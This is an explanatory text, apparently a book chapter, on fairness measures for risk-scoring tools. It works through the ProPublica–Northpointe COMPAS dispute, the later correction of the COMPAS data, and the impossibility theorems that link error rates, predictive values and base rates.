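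According to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018), training for accuracy with no fairness constraint tends to produce scores that are calibrated within groups but violate equalised odds and equal selection rates. This calibration depends on the data revealing group membership well enough for the model to adjust to it. A calibrated score is therefore useful evidence that the predictions are reliable in each group, but poor evidence that the developer took special steps towards fairness.

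### Gaps in negative predictive value

Published comparisons of predictive values focus on the PPV, partly because NPV gaps are harder to measure. Police find out whether the cars they search contain contraband, and lenders find out whether borrowers repay, but they don't learn what was in the cars that were not searched or whether rejected applicants would have repaid. To estimate the NPV of the fraud tool, the agency would have to investigate some of the people the tool did not flag.

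NPV gaps also look small when positives are rare. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients in one group and 2% in another, and a test has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in both. The NPVs are 0.998 and 0.995, which most readers would call equal. But if a hospital sends home 10,000 unflagged patients from each group, about 22 in the first group and 45 in the second have the disease. The false omission rate, 1 minus the NPV, shows this doubling more clearly.

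A gap in NPV matters most when no further checks follow a negative result. A false fraud flag leads to a check that can correct it, but a patient sent home after a false negative may get no further tests until the disease has progressed. If negative results are less reliable in one group, doctors have reason to follow up more closely with patients in that group who test negative.

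## The COMPAS dispute: both measures applied to the same data

Comparing error rates and comparing predictive values can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool, as happened publicly in 2016 with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score was not biased. Both sides used the same records and disagreed very little about the numbers.

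### ProPublica's data

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly uses the score to decide whom to release before trial. They then searched criminal records up to 1 April 2016 for new offences, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%.

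A positive in this analysis is a defendant with a new arrest within two years of the assessment. The two-year period comes from Northpointe's guide to the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count as reoffending. Both sides of the dispute treated a new arrest as reoffending, although some offences never lead to an arrest.

Northpointe labels COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Calculating error rates requires a yes-or-no prediction, so ProPublica combined medium and high scores into one "higher risk" category, citing the remark in Northpointe's guide that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. A flagged defendant is therefore one with a score of 5 or more.

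Finally, ProPublica tried to remove everyone with less than two years of records, but made an error that was discovered three years later. The resulting dataset had 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were White.

| Result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True negatives: no new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positives: no new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
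| False negatives: new arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| True positives: new arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |

All the main figures in the dispute follow from these eight counts.

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| FNR | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| PPV | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |
| NPV | 990 / 1,522 = 65% | 1,139 / 1,600 = 71% |
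| Base rate | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| Selection rate | 2,174 / 3,696 = 59% | 854 / 2,454 = 35% |

ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones. Among people with a new arrest, it had missed White defendants 1.7 times as often as Black ones. Northpointe used the predictive values, which differ much less between the groups, by 4 percentage points in PPV and 6 in NPV, compared with 21 in FPR and 20 in FNR.

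ProPublica had published all four rates for both groups, including the similar PPVs. It had also tried a stricter threshold that flagged only high scores, which gave an FPR of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants. ProPublica later called this disparity starker. The ratio between the FPRs did rise, from about 2 to about 3, but the difference fell from 21 percentage points to 11. COMPAS's separate score for violent crime showed the same pattern as the general score, with FPRs of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants, but PPVs of 21% and 17%.

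### Northpointe's reply and ProPublica's answer

Much of Northpointe's reply, written by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, concerned the choice of denominator. The company called the FPR and FNR "model errors" and 1 − PPV and 1 − NPV "target population errors", and it accused ProPublica of presenting the first kind as the second. By the second kind, which Northpointe preferred, 37% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged White defendants had no new arrest. Among unflagged defendants, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of White defendants had one.

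Northpointe said ProPublica's error figures were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The objection has merit because a judge setting bail, like the fraud investigator, does not yet know the true outcome. The company said the gaps in error rates arose because an unbiased score was applied to groups with different score distributions.

ProPublica accepted that a group with more arrests would have more people flagged, but answered that the flagging looks different from a defendant's perspective. A Black defendant who would not reoffend had a 45% chance of being flagged, which could count against release, compared with 23% for a White defendant who would not reoffend. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's.

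ProPublica also compared selection rates with base rates. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants, while 51% of all Black defendants and 39% of all White defendants reoffended. Equivalently, false positives outnumbered false negatives among Black defendants (805 to 532) but not among White defendants (349 to 461). The comparison depends heavily on ProPublica's cutoff, since a higher one would flag fewer people in both groups.

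In the same answer, ProPublica confused the two denominators. It said that 349 of 1,488 White defendants "categorized as higher risk" had no new arrest, but the 1,488 are all the White defendants with no new arrest, whether or not the tool flagged them. It then said the tool had misclassified 45% of higher-risk Black defendants and 23% of higher-risk White defendants. The correct shares are 37% for Black defendants and 41% for White defendants, which reverses the gap.

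ProPublica made a similar mistake in its technical response. It cited likelihood ratios (TPR divided by FPR) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants, and concluded that a White defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, although its own PPVs show the opposite. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a higher score multiplies the odds of reoffending, so the final odds also depend on the starting odds. For Black defendants, the starting odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, and a higher score raised them to 1.70, a probability of 63%. For White defendants, a higher score raised the odds from 0.65 to 1.45, a probability of 59%. Higher scores were therefore more informative about White defendants, but White defendants who received them were still slightly less likely to reoffend than Black defendants who did.

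Neither slip affects the original finding on error rates. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* later reported on research that traced the disparity to the test's design, and Chouldechova attributes it to the difference in base rates.

### The test-bias standard

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, researchers outside the company, wrote a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that ProPublica had ignored the established standards for bias in educational and psychological tests. Like Cleary's work on the SAT, these standards concern whether a score means the same in every group. The researchers applied them to 5,278 of the Black and White defendants in ProPublica's data.

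| COMPAS category | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. In a random pair of defendants, one with a new arrest and one without, the one with the arrest had the higher score about 70% of the time when both were Black and 69% when both were White. Flores and colleagues also used regression to predict new arrests from the score, age, sex and race. Race made no significant difference once the score was in the model, and the relationship between score and arrest was equally steep for both groups. They concluded that a COMPAS score means roughly the same thing for a Black defendant as for a White one.

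The two groups' rates were only roughly equal, because Black defendants had a higher rate of new arrests in all three categories, with a six-point gap in the lowest. Some of that gap may come from Black defendants having higher scores within the low category. The regression also adjusts for age and sex, so it is a slightly different test from calibration within groups, which uses the score alone.

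ProPublica had run a regression in the other direction, using race, new arrests, criminal history, age and sex to predict whether a defendant would get a higher score. It found Black defendants 45% more likely to get one. Flores and colleagues objected that this reversed the order of events, since the score comes before the arrest. But ProPublica's regression is close to a test of equalised odds, while the one by Flores and colleagues is close to a test of sufficiency. Both are reasonable tests, and their results do not contradict each other because they concern different criteria.

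Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed its reoffending score for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. This is a reason to be cautious in judging COMPAS as a product, but a weaker defence of its use in Broward County, where it affects defendants awaiting trial.

Their last objection was that ProPublica had merged three risk categories into two. They recommended trying both possible cutoffs, and their results showed the gap in error rates at both. With medium and high scores flagged, the FPR was 42% for Black defendants and 22% for White defendants, and the FNR was 28% and 50%. With only high scores flagged, the FPR was 14% and 5%, and the FNR was 62% and 80%. The stricter cutoff undermines ProPublica's comparison of selection rates with base rates, because it flags 27% of Black defendants and 11% of White defendants, far below the share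 of each group who reoffended.

### The reoffenders who should not have been in the data

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein identified a mistake that ProPublica, Northpointe, and Flores and colleagues had all missed. The arrest records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed these people if they had no new arrest, but mistakenly kept them if they had one. For example, it kept people assessed in October 2014 who were arrested the following spring, but removed people assessed that same month who had no new arrest.

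The file therefore held 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded, in addition to the 2,253 who belonged. Removing the 998 lowers the overall base rate from 45% to 36%. The true negatives and false positives stay the same, and the other figures change as follows.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,369 | 969 | 505 | 330 |
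| False negatives | 532 | 375 | 461 | 314 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| NPV | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

Correcting ProPublica's mistake leaves the gaps in FPR and FNR almost unchanged, so its main finding still holds. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the PPV gap grows from 4 percentage points to 6. In the corrected data, just over half of the flagged White defendants had no new arrest.

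### Why sampling by outcome changes predictive values

ProPublica had in effect sampled by outcome, because whether recently assessed people stayed in the file depended on whether they had reoffended. The same thing would happen with the fraud tool if an auditor accidentally entered every fraudster in group B twice. The true positives would rise from 160 to 320 and the false negatives from 40 to 80, while the false positives would stay at 160 and the true negatives at 640. The TPR would still be 320 / 400 = 0.80 and the FPR would still be 0.20, but the PPV would rise from 0.50 to 320 / 480 = 0.67, and the NPV would fall from 0.94 to 640 / 720 = 0.89.

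Each error rate is calculated only from people with the same true outcome, so it doesn't depend on how many people had the other outcome, but the predictive values are calculated from people with both outcomes. Multiplying the number of actual positives by a factor k above 1 multiplies the ratio of true to false positives by k, which raises the PPV. In the COMPAS data, k was 1.41 for Black defendants (1,901 / 1,344) and 1.50 for White defendants (966 / 644). The mistake therefore inflated the PPV more for White defendants, which made the two PPVs look closer than they were.

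The FPR could not change, because the mistake added no negatives. The FNR could have changed if the extra reoffenders had scored differently from the others. They might have, since people with a short follow-up could enter the file only by being arrested quickly. But Barenstein found that COMPAS had flagged 62% of the extra reoffenders and 63% of the rest.

Medical researchers often sample by outcome on purpose, choosing some patients who have a disease and some who do not. The share with the disease is then "artificially determined by the researcher", as *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* puts it. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* warns that such a study cannot yield predictive values if nobody knows the size of the population from which the patients came. If the real base rate p is known from elsewhere, however, the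 error rates are enough to calculate them:

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

For Black defendants, combining the original TPR of 0.72 and FPR of 0.45 with the corrected base rate of 0.43 gives a PPV of 0.55, which matches Barenstein's figure.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) calls the COMPAS dataset "widely used and widely criticized", and some researchers still use the uncorrected records. For example, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) trains and tests classifiers on 6,172 people selected by ProPublica's criteria, of whom 45.5% are reoffenders. That paper studies error rates among people with the same outcome, so the error in the records should have little effect on its results. But if these records are used to estimate a defendant's probability of a new arrest, the estimates will generally be too high.

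## Why equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict when base rates differ

COMPAS could not have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria for fairness. Black and White defendants in the data were rearrested at different rates, and when base rates differ, no tool that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong can have both equal error rates and equal predictive values. Several researchers independently proved versions of this in 2016, during the dispute. Chouldechova proved it for flags, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved it for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Researchers in educational testing had already shown by the 1970s that several of their own definitions of fairness could not all hold at once, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recall in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

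### How the base rate connects the rates

Among flagged people, the ratio of fraudsters to honest people is TP / FP. This is the same as PPV / (1 − PPV), the odds that a flag is correct. In a group of N people, the tool flags N × p × TPR fraudsters and N × (1 − p) × FPR honest people. Dividing the first number by the second gives

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR].

The first factor on the right is the odds of fraud before anyone looks at the flag. The second is the likelihood ratio, by which a flag multiplies those odds. The same reasoning for unflagged people gives the odds that the absence of a flag is correct:

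NPV / (1 − NPV) = [(1 − p) / p] × [TNR / FNR].

The original fraud tool has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, so a flag is equally strong evidence in both and multiplies the odds of fraud by 4. Because the base rates differ, those odds rise from 1 to 4 in group A (a PPV of 0.80) but from 1/4 to 1 in group B (a PPV of 0.50). Similarly, not being flagged multiplies the odds of honesty by 4, from 1 to 4 in group A (an NPV of 0.80) and from 4 to 16 in group B (an NPV of 0.94).

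Chouldechova rearranges the first identity to put the FPR on the left, and writes the TPR as 1 − FNR:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For group B, this gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.20, which matches the group's actual rate. For Black defendants in ProPublica's original COMPAS data, it gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448, matching the 45% ProPublica reported. Barenstein's correction lowers the first factor to 0.749 and raises the second to 0.831, so the result is still 45%.

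If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor in the formula can differ between them, so their FPRs must be proportional to their odds of being positive. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for White defendants as it did for Black defendants, the FPR for White defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

When PPVs are equal, the group with the higher base rate must have a lower ratio of TPR to FPR, but the difference can come from either rate or both. Chouldechova expects that group to generally have a higher FPR and a lower FNR, as Black defendants did. The second version of the fraud tool, with PPVs of 0.80 in both groups, has the same pattern. But a tool could also have a PPV of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 in both groups if its TPR were 0.80 in group B and only 0.20 in group A. Honest people in both groups would then be equally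 likely to be flagged, but the tool would miss most fraudsters in group A.

### The exceptions

Suppose the base rates differ and each group contains both fraudsters and honest people. A tool with no false positives can still satisfy equalised odds and have equal PPVs, though its NPVs may differ. All its flags are correct, so its PPV is 1 in both groups, even if it misses many fraudsters. For example, an agency would meet both criteria if it flagged only people who confessed, nobody confessed falsely, and fraudsters in both groups confessed equally often.

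Also requiring equal NPVs rules out this possibility. The table gives the extreme cases for base rates of 0.50 in group A and 0.20 in group B.

| Whom the tool flags in each group | TPR | FPR | PPV in A and B | NPV in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fraudsters, no honest people | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Half the fraudsters, no honest people | 0.5 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.89 |
| All fraudsters, half the honest people | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 1 and 1 |
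| No fraudsters, half the honest people | 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.50 and 0.80 |
| Everybody | 1 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.20 | Undefined |
| No fraudsters, all honest people | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Only the first and last rows have equal PPVs and equal NPVs. The first tool is always right and the last is always wrong. The always-wrong tool is a real exception, even though reversing its flags would make it perfect. *Classification* overlooks it by stating that the two criteria conflict for every classifier with a nonzero FPR. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, lists tools that flag everybody or nobody as exceptions, but these do not have equal predictive values. If nobody is flagged, for example, the NPV is the share of honest people in the group, which differs between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola cover both true exceptions with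 the single condition that the prediction must determine the outcome.

The other way to avoid the conflict is for the base rates to be equal. The two identities then imply that equal TPRs and FPRs give equal PPVs and NPVs. The reverse holds for any tool whose flags carry some information about fraud, so equalised odds and parity of both predictive values are then equivalent.

These results assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people whose decision to comply with a rule depends partly on how a classifier will treat them. A designer can then choose a classifier with equal error rates and adjust the rewards until both groups comply equally often, which also makes their PPVs equal. But if complying is generally harder for one group, this works only if the rewards differ between groups. In the fraud example, the agency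 might have to pay members of one group more for honesty, or punish their fraud more heavily, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They combine calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- Balance for the negative class: the average score of negatives is the same in both groups.
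- Balance for the positive class: the average score of positives is the same in both groups.

The two balance conditions require only that average scores match between groups, among positives and among negatives. They are weaker than equalised odds for a score, which requires the whole distributions to match. If all the honest people in group A scored 0.20, while half of those in group B scored 0 and half scored 0.40, the averages would match but the distributions would not. Even so, by the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

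The proof begins by adding up the scores in one group. If 200 people have a score of 0.60, their scores add up to 120, and calibration means that 120 of them are fraudsters. The same is true at every other score, so the group's scores add up to its number of fraudsters, N × p.

Now let x be the average score of honest people and y the average score of fraudsters. The group has N × (1 − p) honest people and N × p fraudsters, so its scores also add up to N × (1 − p) × x + N × p × y. Setting the two totals equal and dividing by N gives

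(1 − p)x + py = p,

which rearranges to

y = 1 − [(1 − p) / p]x.

This is the equation of a straight line whose slope depends only on the base rate. For group A it is y = 1 − x, and for group B it is y = 1 − 4x. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and y, so (x, y) must lie on both lines. Because the lines have different slopes, they meet only at x = 0, y = 1. Scores cannot be below 0 or above 1, so every honest person must score 0 and every fraudster 1. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and this restriction disappears. Everyone could then receive a score equal to the common base rate, which would meet all three conditions but be useless for choosing whom to check.

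The calibrated score from the earlier example, with values of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.05, lies on these lines.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of honest people (x) | 0.206 | 0.106 |
| Average score of fraudsters (y) | 0.794 | 0.577 |
| Line for the group | y = 1 − x | y = 1 − 4x |

The slopes differ because calibrated scores in a group must add up to its number of fraudsters, so raising honest people's scores means lowering fraudsters' scores by the same total. Group A has one honest person for each fraudster, so an average score of 0.10 among the honest lowers the fraudsters' average by 0.10, to 0.90. Group B has four honest people for each fraudster, so the same average among the honest lowers the fraudsters' average by 0.40, to 0.60. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes the same lines in terms of errors, treating x as a generalised FPR and 1 − y as a generalised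 FNR.

The theorem covers yes-or-no predictions as a special case. If a tool has equal predictive values in both groups, scoring every flagged person at the PPV and every unflagged person at 1 − NPV gives scores that are calibrated within groups. Equal error rates then make the average scores match. The always-wrong tool is also covered, because its flagged people get a score of 0 and its unflagged people a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

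Calibration is a stronger assumption than the proof needs. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) replace it with the requirement that the difference between the average score and the base rate be the same in each group. Their example has two groups of three people, with two positives in the first group and one in the second. Scores of 2/3 for everyone in the first group and 1/3 for everyone in the second are calibrated. Adding 1/6 to every score destroys calibration but still meets the new condition, since both averages are then 1/6 too high.

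The conflict remains under this weaker condition. A group's average score minus its base rate is

(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(x + 1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side can be the same only if p is the same or if x + 1 − y is zero, which again means x = 0 and y = 1. A developer therefore cannot avoid the theorem by overestimating everyone's risk to the same degree. Stewart and colleagues show that the result also holds if the average score must be the same multiple of the base rate in each group.

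### Separation against sufficiency

For scores of any kind, equal error rates generalize to separation (score and group are independent given the outcome), and equal predictive values generalize to sufficiency (outcome and group are independent given the score). *Classification* shows that if every combination of group, score and outcome can occur, both criteria hold only when group is independent of score and outcome jointly. Knowing a person's score and whether they committed fraud would then reveal nothing about their group, which is impossible if fraud is more common in one group.

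With a yes-or-no outcome, the reason is easy to see. Take any score that both fraudsters and honest people receive.

1. By sufficiency, group A makes up the same share of the fraudsters with that score as of the honest people with that score.
2. By separation, group A's share of the fraudsters with that score equals its share of all fraudsters. The same holds for honest people.
3. Group A must therefore make up the same share of all fraudsters as of all honest people, which happens only if the base rates are equal.

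The original fraud tool satisfies separation. Group A makes up 71% of the fraudsters it flags but only 38% of the honest people it flags. Sufficiency would require these two shares to be equal.

This argument works if even one score is shared by fraudsters and honest people, so when base rates differ, a tool can satisfy both separation and sufficiency only if its score completely determines the outcome. With three or more outcomes, there are other ways to satisfy both. Suppose a tool recognises correct claims perfectly but cannot tell honest mistakes from fraud, so it gives one score to all correct claims and another to all incorrect ones. If fraud makes up the same share of incorrect claims in each group, the tool satisfies both criteria, even if one group makes far more incorrect claims. The requirement that every combination can occur rules out cases like this.

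The result also requires both criteria to apply to the same prediction. *Classification* notes that it does not cover the case where a score satisfies sufficiency and flags derived from that score satisfy separation. Suppose calibrated scores are 0.80 or 0.20 in group A and 0.50 or about 0.06 in group B. A threshold of 0.40 could then produce exactly the flags of the original tool, with equal error rates. Chouldechova's first version, from 2016, missed this possibility because it assumed that applying a threshold to a score with the same meaning in both groups would give equal PPVs. The 2017 version drops the assumption and states the result for predictive parity.

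### Equal selection rates

Equal selection rates conflict with equalised odds for a related reason. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from the fact that a group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

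difference in selection rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

For the fraud tool this is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, the difference between 0.50 and 0.32. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case the tool flags fraudsters and honest people at the same rate, so it does no better than picking names at random.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice between equal error rates and equal selection rates with an invented bank that selects mortgage applications for further review. Of the applicants with long work experience, 33% would repay on time, compared with 10% of those new to the workforce. With a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30 in both groups, the bank selects 43% of experienced applicants and 34% of new ones. If it instead selects 30% of each group and keeps both TPRs at 0.70, the FPR is 0.10 for experienced applicants and 0.26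 for new ones.

Auditors often compare selection rates because they do not know the true outcomes, and some Dutch guidance on discrimination relies on the same comparison. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, recommend first checking whether base rates differ, because enforcing equal selection rates without this check may create a gap in error rates that nobody has measured.

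Equal selection rates conflict with calibration even more directly. A calibrated score's average within a group equals the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores. Flags with equal PPVs and equal NPVs also cannot have equal selection rates when base rates differ. But del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) point out in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* that equal PPVs alone are compatible with equal selection rates.

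Dividing the selection rate by the base rate allows a group with more fraud to have more flags, so it might seem a fairer comparison. Miconi calculates this ratio from ProPublica's COMPAS data and shows that equalizing it conflicts with both equal error rates and equal predictive values when base rates differ and the tool makes both kinds of error. The original fraud tool, which has equal error rates, flags 1.0 person per fraudster in group A and 1.6 in group B. The second version, with equal predictive values, flags 1.2 in group A and 1.0 in group B.

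### Human judges and perfect training

None of these proofs depends on how the predictions are made. If investigators chose files by hand, their choices would still produce true and false positives and negatives, and the same identities would connect the rates. Kleinberg and colleagues and Miconi both stress that their results apply to human decision-makers as well as algorithms. Replacing COMPAS with a judge's assessment of risk would not have removed the conflict, but might have made it harder to detect, because judges rarely write down a score.

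The conflict arises even without poor training or biased data. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that whoever assigns the scores already knows the exact share of positives among people with each set of characteristics, and the theorem still holds. *Classification* makes the same point about the optimal score, which is each person's probability of being a positive given everything in the data. That score satisfies sufficiency for every group that the data identify, so it generally violates separation when base rates differ. Retraining a model to equalise its error rates would make its predictive values differ between groups instead.

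Better data can still reduce the number of errors, but that alone does not determine how much the gaps shrink. Prejudice can also produce unequal rates, for example if an investigator flags people in group B out of dislike. Miconi warns against dismissing such a gap as a mathematical artefact merely because the theorems make some gap unavoidable.

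## Which measures can be equal together, how nearly, and at what cost

When base rates differ between groups, error rates and predictive values cannot all be equal, but many pairs of measures still can be. A group's base rate and any two of its four rates normally determine the rest of its table. An agency can therefore often choose two rates to equalise if it accepts whatever gaps appear in the others. Those gaps may be tolerable, or they may make the tool useless for one group.

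### Pairs of measures in the fraud example

The base rates here are still 0.50 in group A and 0.20 in group B.

| Equal in both groups | What differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.80, FPR 0.20 | PPV | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| TPR 0.80, PPV 0.80 | FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| FPR 0.05, PPV 0.80 | TPR | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| TPR 0.80, NPV 0.80 | FPR | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| FPR 0.20, NPV 0.94 | TPR | 0.95 | 0.80 |
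| PPV 0.80, selection rate 0.20 | TPR | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Equal TPR and equal PPV are fairly easy to achieve together. The tool catches 400 fraudsters in group A and 160 in group B, and wrongly flags 100 honest people in A and 40 in B. But an honest person in A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in B. Garg and colleagues advise anyone who wants both measures equal to check the FPR gap first, because it can be large when base rates differ greatly.

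Equal PPV and equal FPR are much harder to combine. With an FPR of 0.20, the tool wrongly flags 160 people in group B, so a PPV of 0.80 would require 640 correct flags. Group B has only 200 fraudsters, so its TPR would have to be 3.2, which is impossible. Lowering the FPR to 0.05 makes it possible to equalize both measures but leaves A's TPR at 0.20. Equal PPV and equal FPR always make A's TPR a quarter of B's, so choosing other values doesn't help much.

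Requiring equal TPR and equal NPV is even worse for honest people in group B. Their TNR can be at most a quarter of group A's, so the tool must wrongly flag at least 600 of the 800 honest people in B. In the table's version, it flags 80% of B's fraudsters and 80% of B's honest people, so a flagged person in B is no more likely to be a fraudster than anyone else in B.

Garg and colleagues show that if two groups have equal selection rates and equal PPVs, the ratio of their TPRs is the inverse of the ratio of their base rates. Group A's TPR therefore cannot exceed 0.40. If the base rates were 0.50 and 0.45, the limit would be 0.90, and few agencies would object. The size of the gap between base rates matters more here than whether the two criteria are compatible in principle.

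### When the rates need only be close

The exact theorems assume exact equality, which few auditors demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version for scores. Suppose calibration and both balance conditions hold to within a relative error ε. Then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

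With a tolerance of 1%, f is 0.105. The base rates in the fraud example differ by 0.30, which is more than f, so fraudsters in both groups would need an average score of at least 0.895. With a tolerance of 5%, f is 0.32, which is more than the difference in base rates, so the theorem no longer restricts the tool.

That is a weakness of the bound, and the conflict remains at 5%. The two lines from the exact proof, y = 1 − x for group A and y = 1 − 4x for group B, give a tighter limit. If the scores are exactly calibrated and each average may differ between groups by up to 0.05, fraudsters' average score must still be at least about 0.92 in A and 0.87 in B. With the calibrated three-score tool, those averages are 0.79 and 0.58. For calibrated scores with base rates this far apart, it is only a slight exaggeration to call near-equality impossible.

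Flags leave more room for near-equality. Chouldechova worked out which error rates were feasible for Black defendants in the COMPAS data if their PPV could differ from the White PPV of 0.59 by up to 0.05, 0.10 or 0.125. Even the smallest allowance left a large range. If the PPVs had to be equal, lowering the Black FPR from 45% to the White level of 23% would raise the Black FNR from 28% to about 68%. By the same formula, that FNR would be 60% at a Black PPV of 0.64 and 50% at 0.69. At 0.70, both error rates would match those of White defendants.

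Chouldechova thinks that letting the PPVs differ may be the best of the three options, at least in some cases. Keeping the PPVs equal and equalising only one error rate helps either people who reoffend or people who do not, and may widen the gap between groups for the others.

If the fraud tool predicts better, it can also have three measures nearly equal between the groups at once. Suppose it still catches 80% of fraudsters in each group but wrongly flags only 40 honest people in A and 24 in B. The FPRs are then 0.08 and 0.03 and the PPVs 0.91 and 0.87, so TPR, FPR and PPV each differ by no more than 0.05 between the groups. But the NPVs are 0.82 and 0.95, and an honest person in A is still 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as one in B.

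Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of near-equality in *The Possibility of Fairness* by listing combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV for two groups, in steps of one percentage point, and counting those that the identity allows. Over all pairs of base rates, raising the tolerance from zero to 10 percentage points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%. The counts depend on the grid and include combinations that describe very poor tools.

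They then tested real data from five sources, covering exams, loans, diabetes and a US population survey. For each outcome and sensitive attribute, a program searched for a set of people to select that kept FPR, FNR and PPV close across groups, where 30% of those selected were false positives. It found such a set for at least one selection rate in 29 of 32 cases.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Base rates | Selection rates that worked |
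|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Women, men | 44%, 49% | All |
| Travel time | Four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes | Men, women | 45%, 90% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam | Urban, rural | 9%, 27% | None |
| Ukrainian exam | Women, men | 4%, 11% | None |

The program could see the true outcomes when it chose whom to select, which no real predictor can do. Bell and colleagues argue that if a suitable set exists, so does a model that selects it, but that model could be just a memorised list. They leave open how to train one that works on new people. They cite a method by Hsu and colleagues that tries to satisfy several conflicting criteria at once. They also cite Rodolfa and colleagues, who equalised FNRs in four public-policy problems without lowering PPV, though the theorems don't rule that out.

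These measures are harder to equalize together when there are more groups. A group's base rate is an average of its subgroups' base rates, so the largest gap in base rates is at least as wide when people are split by both race and sex as when they are split by race alone.

Bell and colleagues also found that selecting fewer people tends to make near-equality easier, because those with the highest scores are more often true positives. But the gaps also shrink because selecting fewer people lowers the error rates being compared. If the fraud tool had a TPR of 0.20 and a PPV of 0.80 in both groups, the FPRs would be 0.05 in A and 0.0125 in B. All three measures would be within 5 points of each other across the groups, but the tool would miss 80% of fraudsters. Honest people in A would still be four times as likely to be flagged as honest people in B, so an agency that measures gaps as ratios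 would see no improvement.

"Impossible" therefore overstates the conflict when base rates are close, or when an auditor allows gaps of a few percentage points and does not check NPV. The word is reasonable when base rates are far apart and the auditor wants either similar ratios or every score to mean the same thing in both groups.

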